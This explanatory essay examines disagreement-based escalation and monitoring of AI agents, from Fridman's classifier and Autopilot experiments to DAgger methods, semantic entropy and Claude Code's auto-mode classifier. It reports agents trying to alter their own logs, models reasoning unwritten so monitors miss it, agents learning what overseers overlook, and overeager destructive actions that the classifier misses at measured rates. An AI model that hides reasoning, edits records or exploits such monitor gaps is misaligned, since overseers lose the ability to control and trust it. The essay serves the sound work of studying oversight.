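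Developers report similar trends. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links them to ordinary improvements in AI. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can give it more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

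Written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring despite these measurements. Mathematics problems and software tasks aren't directly comparable, but 40 minutes of unwritten thinking is a small part of a 27-hour job, so an agent on a long task probably still has to write down much of its reasoning. This fits AISI's view that monitoring remains useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. But a single harmful decision may need only brief reasoning, which is the kind most likely to go unwritten.

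### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues hold that current agents strain their overseers and also make them less capable ("oversight degrades the overseer"). Overseers who tire of approving requests take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, may trust an agent's plan to describe accurately what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Overseers' skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators.

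Unlike plant controllers, AI models often learn from what people approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that tired overseers will approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and that training on those approvals will produce more such summaries, much as other models learn to produce whatever their grader scores highly. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice.

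The evidence is stronger for the fatigue and the shortcuts than for the feedback loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it presents the feedback loop as a possibility. The loop would be weaker where companies train models on automatic tests instead of human approval.

The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
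| --- | --- |
| Strategic friction | Users record their own view before they see the agent's, or say what assumption an approval rests on |
| Decision design | The agent asks only about set kinds of action and presents related changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Employers plant known errors, and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same |
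| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the task without AI and learn what errors to expect |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running jobs |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving, and have no output targets that discourage careful review |

Asking people to record their own view before seeing the agent's answer is especially relevant to disagreement-based escalation, because it provides a second judgment that the agent hasn't influenced. This is practical for a diagnosis, which a doctor can write down in a sentence, but much less so for a day of programming, where forming an independent view could mean doing much of the work.

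Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Tracking how long people spend on reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

### Programs that read the logs

One reason for less pessimism is that agents also leave unusually complete records, which other programs can read. Two hundred thousand words are too much for a busy operator, but software can read them quickly, and the automated check in Claude Code performed no worse late in a session than early on. Using one AI model to watch another is already common practice. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments all do it.

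The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* tested weak monitors on strong agents and found that they did better with more computing time, and that the extra time helped more when they could read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor its reasoning about them also helped. These methods take a lot of computing, but a company can buy more computing time far more easily than it can speed up a human reader.

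Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but not enough, because people rarely read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. This is a convincing objection to tools that explain an agent's work to a person who must still follow all of it. It is weaker against a program that reads the log itself and calls a person only occasionally, and Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks of this sort among their own remedies.

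The log may be incomplete, which is a harder problem for the optimistic case. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter their own records, so a company has to keep the log where the agent can't change it. Even a secure log contains only the reasoning that the model wrote down. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to rely more on actions. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether that would be enough to prevent harm, even with safeguards that can block or reverse a suspicious step. AISI also warned that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that monitoring depends on, so monitors could become less effective without anyone noticing.

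## How does the method work, and what did its first tests show?

Fridman and colleagues designed their method to monitor what they call a black box, a system whose decisions are visible but whose reasoning is not. Neural networks are hard to explain, and the companies that sell them are often reluctant to reveal errors or uncertainty. Because the method needs only decisions, it can still work with almost any product.

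One of the two experiments used image-recognition networks from the mid-2010s, and the other used the first generation of Autopilot. Both are now dated, but they are still worth studying because the published figures are detailed enough to show where the improvement came from and how much of it depended on assumptions.

### Two systems and an arbitrator

Engineers train the second system to do the same task as the primary one, without any interaction between the two. A program that Fridman and colleagues call the arbitrator compares the systems' decisions, but it doesn't determine which system is right.

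Engineers had long combined networks by merging their predictions into one answer, which is usually a little more accurate than any single prediction. Merging hides disagreement between the networks, whereas Fridman and colleagues use it as a sign that the case may be hard. They suggest that when both systems are very good at the task, their disagreement may be at least as informative as their agreement.

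### One image classifier checks another

The image test used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image-recognition systems. Each picture has one official label from a list of 1,000. The primary system was a network called ResNet-50, and the second was VGG-16. Both labelled the same 50,000 pictures, and the arbitrator flagged the 11,645 (23.3%) on which their first choices differed.

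Researchers score networks on ImageNet in two ways. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong. Top-5 error is the share for which the official label is not among the network's five best guesses.

| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks' predictions merged | 24.4% | 7.8% |
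| ResNet-50, with 11,645 random pictures reviewed | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-50, with the 11,645 disputed pictures reviewed | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Combining the predictions barely helped. Reviewing the images on which the predictions differed cut top-1 error by more than half, a much larger reduction than reviewing the same number of randomly chosen images.

The 10.7% follows from the precision and recall that Fridman and colleagues report. With a precision of 62.4%, ResNet-50 was wrong on about 7,266 of the 11,645 disputed pictures. It made 12,600 errors in all, which is 25.2% of 50,000. The reviewer therefore saw 7,266 / 12,600 of the errors, which matches the reported recall of 57.6% apart from rounding. Correcting them leaves 5,334 errors, or 10.7% of all pictures. The published percentages imply these approximate counts:

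| | VGG-16 gives the same label | VGG-16 gives a different label | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 right | 33,021 | 4,379 | 37,400 |
| ResNet-50 wrong | 5,334 | 7,266 | 12,600 |
| Total | 38,355 | 11,645 | 50,000 |

In each of the remaining 5,334 errors, both networks gave the same wrong label, so nobody reviewed the picture. A more skilled reviewer could not have reduced this number.

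In a preprint and in the web listing of their 2019 workshop paper, Fridman and colleagues wrote that disagreement is "sufficient to arbitrarily improve" accuracy, given human supervision. In the workshop paper's abstract, they wrote only that it is sufficient to improve accuracy. The weaker claim is the accurate one. With a continuous output such as a steering angle, engineers could keep lowering the threshold until a person reviewed nearly everything, but then the person would be doing the job. With labels, they can't do even that, because no threshold catches cases where the systems give identical answers.

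The top-5 results show how precision drops when the primary system makes fewer errors. The arbitrator still compares first choices, so it flags the same 11,645 pictures, but ResNet-50 makes only about 4,000 errors by this more lenient standard. Precision falls to 22.2%, while recall rises slightly to 64.6%. In many of the disputes, both networks had the official label in their top five but ranked it differently.

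Random review is also an easy baseline to beat. Image networks normally produce a confidence figure with each label, so an obvious alternative is to review the 11,645 pictures on which ResNet-50 is least confident. Fridman and colleagues didn't try this, since they assumed the primary system was a black box that outputs only its final answer. They showed that disagreement finds errors much better than chance does, but not that a second network is worth adding when the primary system's own confidence is available.

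### The reviewer who is always right

Fridman and colleagues calculated the error rate in this experiment by assuming that a human would label every disputed picture correctly; no person reviewed any pictures.

The headline figure depends on the assumption more than it appears to. VGG-16 made about 14,500 errors. Of these, 5,334 were shared errors, and another 4,379 were on pictures that ResNet-50 got right. On the remaining 4,787 or so, which were disputed, both networks were wrong but gave different labels. VGG-16 was right on only about 2,479 of the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

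About two thirds of the improvement comes from labels that neither network proposed and the reviewer had to supply. If the reviewer could only choose between the two networks' labels, and always chose the right one when it was there, top-1 error would fall from 25.2% to 20.2% instead of 10.7%. The second network is useful mainly for flagging images for review. When exactly one network was right, it was usually ResNet-50, so switching to VGG-16's answer in every dispute would have made the results worse.

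A simple formula shows what happens when the reviewer makes mistakes. Let E be the primary system's error rate, q the share of cases escalated, p the precision, and h the reviewer's error rate on the escalated cases. The error rate after review is

E − q(p − h).

With a perfect reviewer, this gives 25.2% − 23.3% × 62.4%, or 10.7%. If the reviewer is wrong on one disputed picture in ten, the result is 13.0%, still a large improvement.

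The formula also shows that review does harm when the reviewer's replacement answers are wrong more often than the primary system's, which are wrong on a share p of the escalated cases. A reviewer can easily do better than ResNet-50 on top-1 error, because it was wrong on 62.4% of the disputed pictures. But if precision p is 4%, as it can easily be when the primary system is nearly always right, the reviewer has to be right on more than 96% of the escalated cases to reduce errors.

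Evidence from ImageNet suggests that even good reviewers make some errors. In the *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), one expert annotator practised on 500 pictures and another on 100, because few people know all 1,000 categories. On a set of 204 pictures, the researchers put the error rate of an "optimistic" human annotator at 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet, a leading network. A real reviewer in the disagreement test would probably have had a higher error rate, because the annotators could give up to five labels per picture, which is easier than naming one, and their pictures weren't selected for being hard, as disputed pictures are.

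Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, study a related arrangement in which a person and an AI system both judge every case. They prove that the combination is more accurate than either alone only if the two can correct enough of each other's errors. In seven clinical datasets, they also found a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the AI system can discourage people from correcting it. If the same happens with escalated cases, improving the primary system could reduce the benefit of review, both by lowering precision and by making the reviewer more likely to accept the system's remaining mistakes.

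### Errors in the answer key

ImageNet's official labels are less reliable than the experiment assumes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the validation set used in the test and found that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. A third of the pictures have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

The imaginary reviewer is "always right" only by the test's standard, so a person in that role would have to give the incorrect official label for a mislabelled picture. In some disputes, both networks may have been right. If a picture shows a desk with a computer on it, one network might answer "desk" and the other "monitor", but only the answer matching the official label would count as correct.

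The number of shared errors is uncertain for the same reason. When two networks agree on a label that differs from the official one, the official label may be wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) provides some support for this in its study of ImageNet-Hard, a test built from pictures that models tend to get wrong. About half of those pictures come from ImageNet. In an earlier relabelling project, raters had rejected every proposed label for 39% of the ImageNet pictures that the researchers could match to that project, compared with 6% of the validation set as a whole. Pictures that models tend to get wrong are therefore much more likely to have doubtful labels.

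As far as these studies show, nobody has recalculated the ResNet-50 and VGG-16 result with corrected labels, so the true number of shared errors could be well below 5,334, though it is unlikely to be close to zero. The published percentages show a good deal of overlap, although Fridman and colleagues were surprised that two similar networks trained on the same pictures did not fail in the same way. Both networks were wrong on about 20% of the pictures, compared with 7% if their errors had been unrelated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also finds shared errors in most of the pairs of newer models it tests, by looking for cases in which both models accept a statement and its opposite.

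### Autopilot against a neural network

The driving experiment compared Autopilot's steering angles with those of a neural network. The data came from 16 Teslas and covered 420 hours of driving with Autopilot on, or about 45 million video frames.

Fridman and colleagues compared five ways of preparing the network's video input. The best one used three images, each showing what had changed during a different third of the previous second. This gave more accurate steering than a single video frame, which contains no information about movement. Most of the recorded driving was in a straight line, which would have taught the network to steer too little, so the researchers selected about 100,000 training frames with a more even spread of steering angles.

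The network learned from periods in which Autopilot was keeping the car in its lane, so the steering angles it learned to reproduce were largely Autopilot's. This weakens the claim that the two systems are independent. If Autopilot regularly steered badly on a certain kind of road, the network could have learned the same error, and comparing the two systems would not have revealed it.

The arbitrator compares the two steering angles in three steps:

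1. It limits each angle to between −10 and 10 degrees and divides it by 10, so that both lie between −1 and 1.
2. For each video frame, it takes the difference between the two numbers. It then adds up the differences over 30 frames, which is one second.
3. It flags a disagreement if the total exceeds a threshold, δ.

If a is Autopilot's normalised angle and b is the network's, and differences count equally in both directions, the total is

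D = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |a₃₀ − b₃₀|.

The largest possible value is 60, when the two systems steer hard in opposite directions for a full second. The best threshold in the test was 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees. Adding up the differences over a full second prevents a brief jerk in one system's steering from triggering a warning. The 10-degree limit is a drawback on sharp bends, because angles of 12 and 30 degrees in the same direction count as identical. It works better on highways, which the researchers designed the system for.

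To test whether disagreement marks difficult moments, Fridman and colleagues used 6,500 disengagements, moments when Autopilot switched off and the driver took over. Either the driver or Autopilot could initiate one. The researchers drew half their test windows from the periods between five seconds before a disengagement and one second after it, and half from the rest of the driving. With the threshold at 10, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate averaged 9.6%, which gives the reported accuracy of 90.4%.

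Including the second after the disengagement probably inflates the result. By then the driver is steering, so the steering angle recorded from the car is the driver's. If the driver turns the wheel to change lanes, that angle will immediately differ from the prediction of a network that assumes the car will stay in its lane. Some of the 90.4% may therefore be takeovers detected only after they had happened, too late for a warning.

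### What 90.4% would mean on the road

Fridman and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy on a sample in which half of the windows came from disengagement periods, which are a small part of actual driving. Their abstract describes this result as the ability to predict 90.4% of disengagements, which sounds like recall rather than accuracy.

The researchers didn't publish results at the natural rate, so the following calculation is an illustration. It assumes that all 6,500 disengagements fall within the 420 hours, that their six-second periods don't overlap, and that the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both 9.6%.

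The disengagement periods last 6,500 × 6 = 39,000 seconds in total. The 420 hours contain 1,512,000 seconds, so the base rate is 39,000 / 1,512,000, or about 2.6%. Applying the error rates to each group gives these rounded figures:

| Seconds of driving | Warning | No warning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a disengagement period | 35,300 | 3,700 | 39,000 |
| At other times | 141,400 | 1,331,600 | 1,473,000 |
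| Total | 176,700 | 1,335,300 | 1,512,000 |

Only about 20% of warnings (35,300 of 176,700) would correspond to a disengagement. That precision is nearly eight times what random warnings would achieve. The warning would be on for about seven minutes in every hour. Accuracy is a poor measure at this base rate, because a program that never gave a warning would be right 97.4% of the time.

The 20% precision estimate depends on its assumptions. Precision would be about 11% if the disengagements came from twice as many hours of driving. It would be higher if the threshold produced fewer false alarms and more misses, with the same average of 9.6%. The driver would also receive several flagged seconds in a row as one warning, so the share of separate warnings followed by a disengagement could be higher or lower than 20%.

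Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) had already shown, in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, that most warnings from a sensitive alarm can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low, because collisions are so rare. They also noted that drivers dislike false warnings. Disengagements are much more common than collisions, so a steering monitor that warned only of imminent crashes would need a far lower false-alarm rate to reach the same precision.

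### Not every takeover is a difficult moment

These calculations treat a disengagement as evidence that Autopilot needed help. Fridman and colleagues do the same, but they describe the disengagements in two different ways. In the abstract, they say that people had labelled them as challenging. In the description of the experiment, they count all 6,500 and treat each one as a scene that a human would handle better, without describing any labelling procedure.

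Later work from the same MIT project suggests many of the 6,500 were probably routine. For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, annotators examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", fewer than one for every two disengagements.

Yang, McKerral and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Takeover Context Matters* (2023) by analysing how cars moved after 525 takeovers by eight men driving Teslas. In 324 of them, the car continued at highway speed with little change in speed or steering. In another 119, the driver braked, often for an exit or foreseeable slow traffic. Only about 80 belonged to groups with strong acceleration, evasive manoeuvres or swerves to the right. These mostly happened in slow traffic, and the researchers linked them to unwanted actions by Autopilot. About 42% of all takeovers came within a minute of the car leaving the highway.

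A smooth takeover can still come at a difficult moment, because a good driver may act before anything goes wrong. But people also switch Autopilot off for reasons unrelated to its steering. Yang and colleagues cite *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study in which Tesla users gave reasons that included being stuck behind a slower vehicle and the length of the trip, and some didn't know why they had taken over.

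If slightly under half of disengagements were tricky, and the warnings detected tricky and routine ones equally well, only about one warning in eleven would correspond to a tricky disengagement. This estimate is again only illustrative, because it combines figures from different samples. It may also understate the method's accuracy, because the test counts a warning with no disengagement as false, even though the road may have been difficult and Autopilot may have coped while the driver watched closely. To settle this, annotators would have to examine the flagged moments as well as the disengagements, without knowing which were which.

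The choice of drivers adds to the uncertainty. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer points out that the MIT project recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts gather, and gave people who borrowed its cars more training than ordinary buyers get. Niedermeyer admits to a strained history with Fridman, and he was criticising the follow-up study, not the disagreement experiment. But his objection matters for any test that uses these drivers' takeovers as its standard, because less careful drivers might leave Autopilot on when it needs help.

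### Would drivers respond better?

The version that ran live in a Tesla Model S displayed both steering angles and the warning on a 23-inch screen mounted over the centre of the dashboard. It updated the screen less than 200 milliseconds after receiving a camera image. During an evening rush-hour drive, it appeared to warn of several difficult situations.

The drive showed that the comparison can run in real time, but not that it makes driving safer. Fridman and colleagues did not measure whether drivers looked up sooner, took over more often when they should have, or steered better afterwards. To find out, they could have switched the warnings on for a random selection of trips and compared drivers' reactions with and without them. A large screen might even have made driving less safe by drawing the driver's eyes away from the road just as conditions became difficult.

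The display's warning text became redder as the disagreement between the two systems grew. In a video of the demonstration, Fridman and colleagues acknowledge that viewers could get the impression that the systems were disagreeing all the time. They also call Autopilot "by far the superior" of the two. A driver who learned this from experience could reasonably assume that most warnings came from the neural network's mistakes, and might start to ignore them.

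The same comparison can monitor a human driver. If the network's output differs from the driver's steering, the driver may be distracted, or the road may be hard to read. The researchers suggest warning the driver in this case too, but they didn't test how well it would work.

Their results better support another use they propose, which is finding unusual driving scenes for training future systems. Most driving is uneventful, and engineers need examples of the rare moments when a system struggles. They can review flagged video days later, so it doesn't matter if a warning comes a second too late for the driver. At 20% precision, four in five flagged clips would waste some of their time, but nobody would have to make a decision at highway speed.

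## What can serve as the second signal?

The second signal in the Autopilot experiment was a neural network that did the same job and had learned much of it from Autopilot. Engineers can also compare a system with a spare sensor, a written rule or the user's instructions. The second signal can expose an error only if it differs from the primary system in a relevant way, such as its training, the information it receives or the question it answers.

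| Second signal | What counts as disagreement | Errors it can expose | Errors it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several models trained on one task | A wide spread of outputs | Errors in unfamiliar situations | Errors in familiar but difficult situations |
| The same model, asked repeatedly | Answers with different meanings | Guesses | Settled mistakes |
| An independent sensor | A gap between two readings | A faulty instrument | Bad decisions based on good readings |
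| A fixed rule | An action outside a set limit | Whatever the rule's author foresaw | Everything else |
| A check against the user's instructions | A verdict that the user did not authorise the action | Overreach | Authorised work done badly |
| A panel of AI judges | A split or hesitant verdict | Cases that divide the judges | Misjudgements that the judges share |

### Committees of models

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) uses disagreement to decide what a learner should ask its teacher. The algorithm trains several "students" on the same labelled examples. It then looks for a new example that half the students put in one category and half in the other, and asks the teacher to label it.

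A guessing game shows how disagreement can identify informative questions. A teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1, and two students ask whether it is higher or lower than other numbers. Suppose the answers so far place the secret between 0.4 and 0.6. A random question will probably fall outside that range and teach the students nothing, as a question about 0.9 would. But if each student guesses a number within the range, say 0.45 and 0.58, they disagree only about questions between their guesses, so every disputed question narrows the range. The average error falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of questions when they are random, but exponentially when they are disputed. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that the exponential fall holds for a committee of two whenever the average information gained per question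 stays above some fixed minimum.

The same game shows how a committee can miss an error. If the secret is 0.5 and the students have picked 0.55 and 0.58, both will say that 0.52 is lower than the secret. Both are wrong, but they agree, so nobody asks the teacher. This happens even though the students have learned correctly from their examples. Disputed examples also take longer to find as the students improve, with the search time growing in inverse proportion to their error rate.

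Robotics researchers use similar comparisons to decide when a robot in training should hand control to its teacher. They started from the DAgger algorithm, in which the robot acts, the teacher says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the robot retrains on those answers. This requires the teacher's constant attention. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduced the work with SafeDAgger, which uses one extra network instead of a committee to predict, without asking the teacher, whether the learner's steering would differ from the teacher's by more than a set amount.

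A test of SafeDAgger in a racing simulator used a rule-based program as the teacher. After basic training, the extra network handed control to the teacher 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic, which was enough for the car to complete its test laps. However, the extra network takes its input from the learner's own image processing. If the learner fails to register an obstacle, the extra network may have no information about it either, and so may not hand over control.

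Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, found that even comparing a learner with a competent teacher can mislead. In a simulation of balancing a pendulum, the learner's action sometimes matched the teacher's by chance in positions it had never learned to handle, many of them dangerous. A rule based only on the difference between their actions let the learner act there. Menda and colleagues did better with a committee of ten networks, because the networks gave similar answers only in positions close to their training examples. Their full method requires both a small difference from the teacher and a small spread within the committee. When escalation depends on disagreement, then, a momentary match with a reliable second signal is weak evidence that the primary system can handle what comes next.

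### ThriftyDAgger, step by step

A committee's spread mainly indicates how unfamiliar a situation is, but some familiar situations are also hard. A robot that threads a ring over a peg has seen the final placement in every demonstration, yet it has little room for error there. ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, designed for such tasks, therefore adds an estimate of risk:

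1. A person demonstrates the task. Engineers train several control programs, each on a different random sample of the demonstrations.
2. In each new situation, every program proposes a movement. The algorithm calculates the variance of the proposals for each component of the movement, such as left–right or up–down, and averages the results. This is the novelty score.
3. A separate network estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. The risk score is one minus this estimate.
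4. The operator sets a budget, such as requests for help in 1% of time steps. The algorithm picks thresholds for novelty and risk that 1% of the situations the robot has already visited would exceed.
5. If either score passes its threshold, the person takes control.
6. The robot gets control back when its proposed movement is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter threshold. The stricter threshold prevents control from switching back and forth.
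7. After each attempt, the robot retrains on what the person did.

In the simulated ring task, robots trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for robots trained by a person who watched throughout and chose when to step in, and 24 for robots trained with SafeDAgger. Part of the advantage may come from extra teaching, since the person performed about 44 actions per successful training attempt with ThriftyDAgger and about 20 when deciding for themselves when to step in.

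Hoque and colleagues also removed one score at a time. When the trained robots could still call for help, they succeeded in all 20 attempts with both scores, 18 with novelty alone and 12 with risk alone. The committee's novelty score seems to help more than the risk score, although 20 attempts are too few to be sure.

Ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with the next best algorithm. They also averaged 5.1 when people watched all three robots instead of playing the game and decided for themselves when to help.

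Later researchers found that the committee's spread is often a poor guide to when a robot needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a simulated drive in which the car in front suddenly turned right. A human supervisor thought the learner needed help, but its committee showed no unusual spread. On another drive, the spread triggered a request for help on a bend that the learner was handling well. Cai, Peng and Zhou chose these two examples to motivate a rival method, but they fit the results in *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), where ThriftyDAgger, tested on real robot arms, often asked for help during attempts that were going well.

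Reward-DAgger replaces the committee with a separate model that uses camera images and the task description to estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. It calls a person if that estimate drops sharply or stalls. Because this signal doesn't depend on how the robot chooses its movements, the same settings worked on different tasks and with different control programs. On four simulated tasks, its best settings achieved a balanced accuracy of at least 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts it flagged and the share of successful attempts it left alone.

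The outside model can detect a problem only after progress drops or stalls, so Li and colleagues consider the method less suitable where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. A committee can warn of trouble before the robot moves, but it raises more false alarms.

### Asking the same model again

Training a committee of large language models would be expensive. Asking one model the same question several times is cheaper, and the answers can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right variant in one answer and a different one in the next.

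Simply counting different answers would exaggerate the disagreement, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings. They collect ten answers and use a language model to put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, they then calculate

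H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. If all ten answers mean the same, H is 0. If seven agree, two give another answer and one gives a third, H is about 0.80. A system can escalate any question on which H exceeds a threshold.

One measure of how well this works is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy (H) than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. The method can still group answers incorrectly. When a model gave a launch date as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated the difference as uncertainty. This problem would be worse for coding agents, because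 most bugs have several acceptable fixes.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on errors that four models repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 extra answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

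That result is close to true by definition, since errors that repeat every time have almost no entropy. More importantly, as models in two families grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion, varying errors became much rarer, but repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors, so asking again should catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

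The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may add to the problem. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after that training on about 22,000 factual questions. Errors to which the models gave a probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. The trained models repeated 68.4% of these confident errors identically when asked each question ten more times. The researchers also report results for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the untrained models and 0.51 for the trained ones, where 0.5 is chance.

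The 0.51 is hard to reconcile with Farquhar and colleagues' results, because their models also had assistant training and still scored about 0.79. The questions may explain part of the gap, since many of Huang and colleagues' questions concern obscure subjects, on which trained models tend to consistently give the same made-up answer. Both groups used models far smaller than today's best, so neither figure applies directly to current systems.

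### Independent sensors and fixed rules

Two sensors that measure the same quantity can expose a fault that repeated questioning would not reveal, but only if something compares their readings. The Boeing 737 MAX lacked an effective comparison of this kind.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, one on each side of the nose. Its flight software included a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high. On each flight, MCAS used only one of the sensors, so a single false reading could set it off. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also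 crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had meant every MAX to warn its pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software activated the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Most airlines had not bought the display, so the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, before either crash, and the company planned to correct it in a later software update.

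Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The aircraft had flown with the same faulty sensor the day before, and that crew had landed safely. With a working alert, the crew could have reported the disagreement to the mechanics, who might then have found the fault.

It is less clear that the alert would have saved either flight once the nose started to drop. The pilots would have learned that the sensors differed, but not that MCAS was moving the tail, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual. Boeing's redesigned software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The comparison can't show which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. When doing nothing is safe and there are only seconds to act, stopping the action automatically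 is better than asking a person to settle the disagreement.

AI agents can benefit from independent readings too. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated check now receives the state of the project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. The check no longer has to infer from the conversation what the command would destroy.

A fixed rule is simpler still. It sets a limit, and any action beyond it counts as disagreement. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the check should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks. Users who want to do this have to leave the mode or run the command themselves.

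Rules are predictable, and a persuasive explanation from the agent can't change them. But they catch only what their author foresaw. A rule that blocks a particular delete command won't stop a script that deletes the same files another way.

### Checking actions against the user's instructions

Claude Code's auto mode tries to fill that gap with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

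The classifier checks whether the user authorised what the agent is about to do, whereas a second coding agent would work out what it would have done in the agent's place. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent prepares to delete branches on the shared server. The command may be technically correct, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's guidelines require the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

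The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve an action, or the results of earlier actions, which could carry malicious instructions from a web page directly to it. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the actions, which missed the least but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

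The omissions limit what the classifier can detect. If an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented.

Each action goes through up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Only if it says "block" does it consider the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions from its employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data:

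| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many overeager actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

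In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had authorised it. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Fixed rules could block some of these actions, but they would also block overwrites that users do want.

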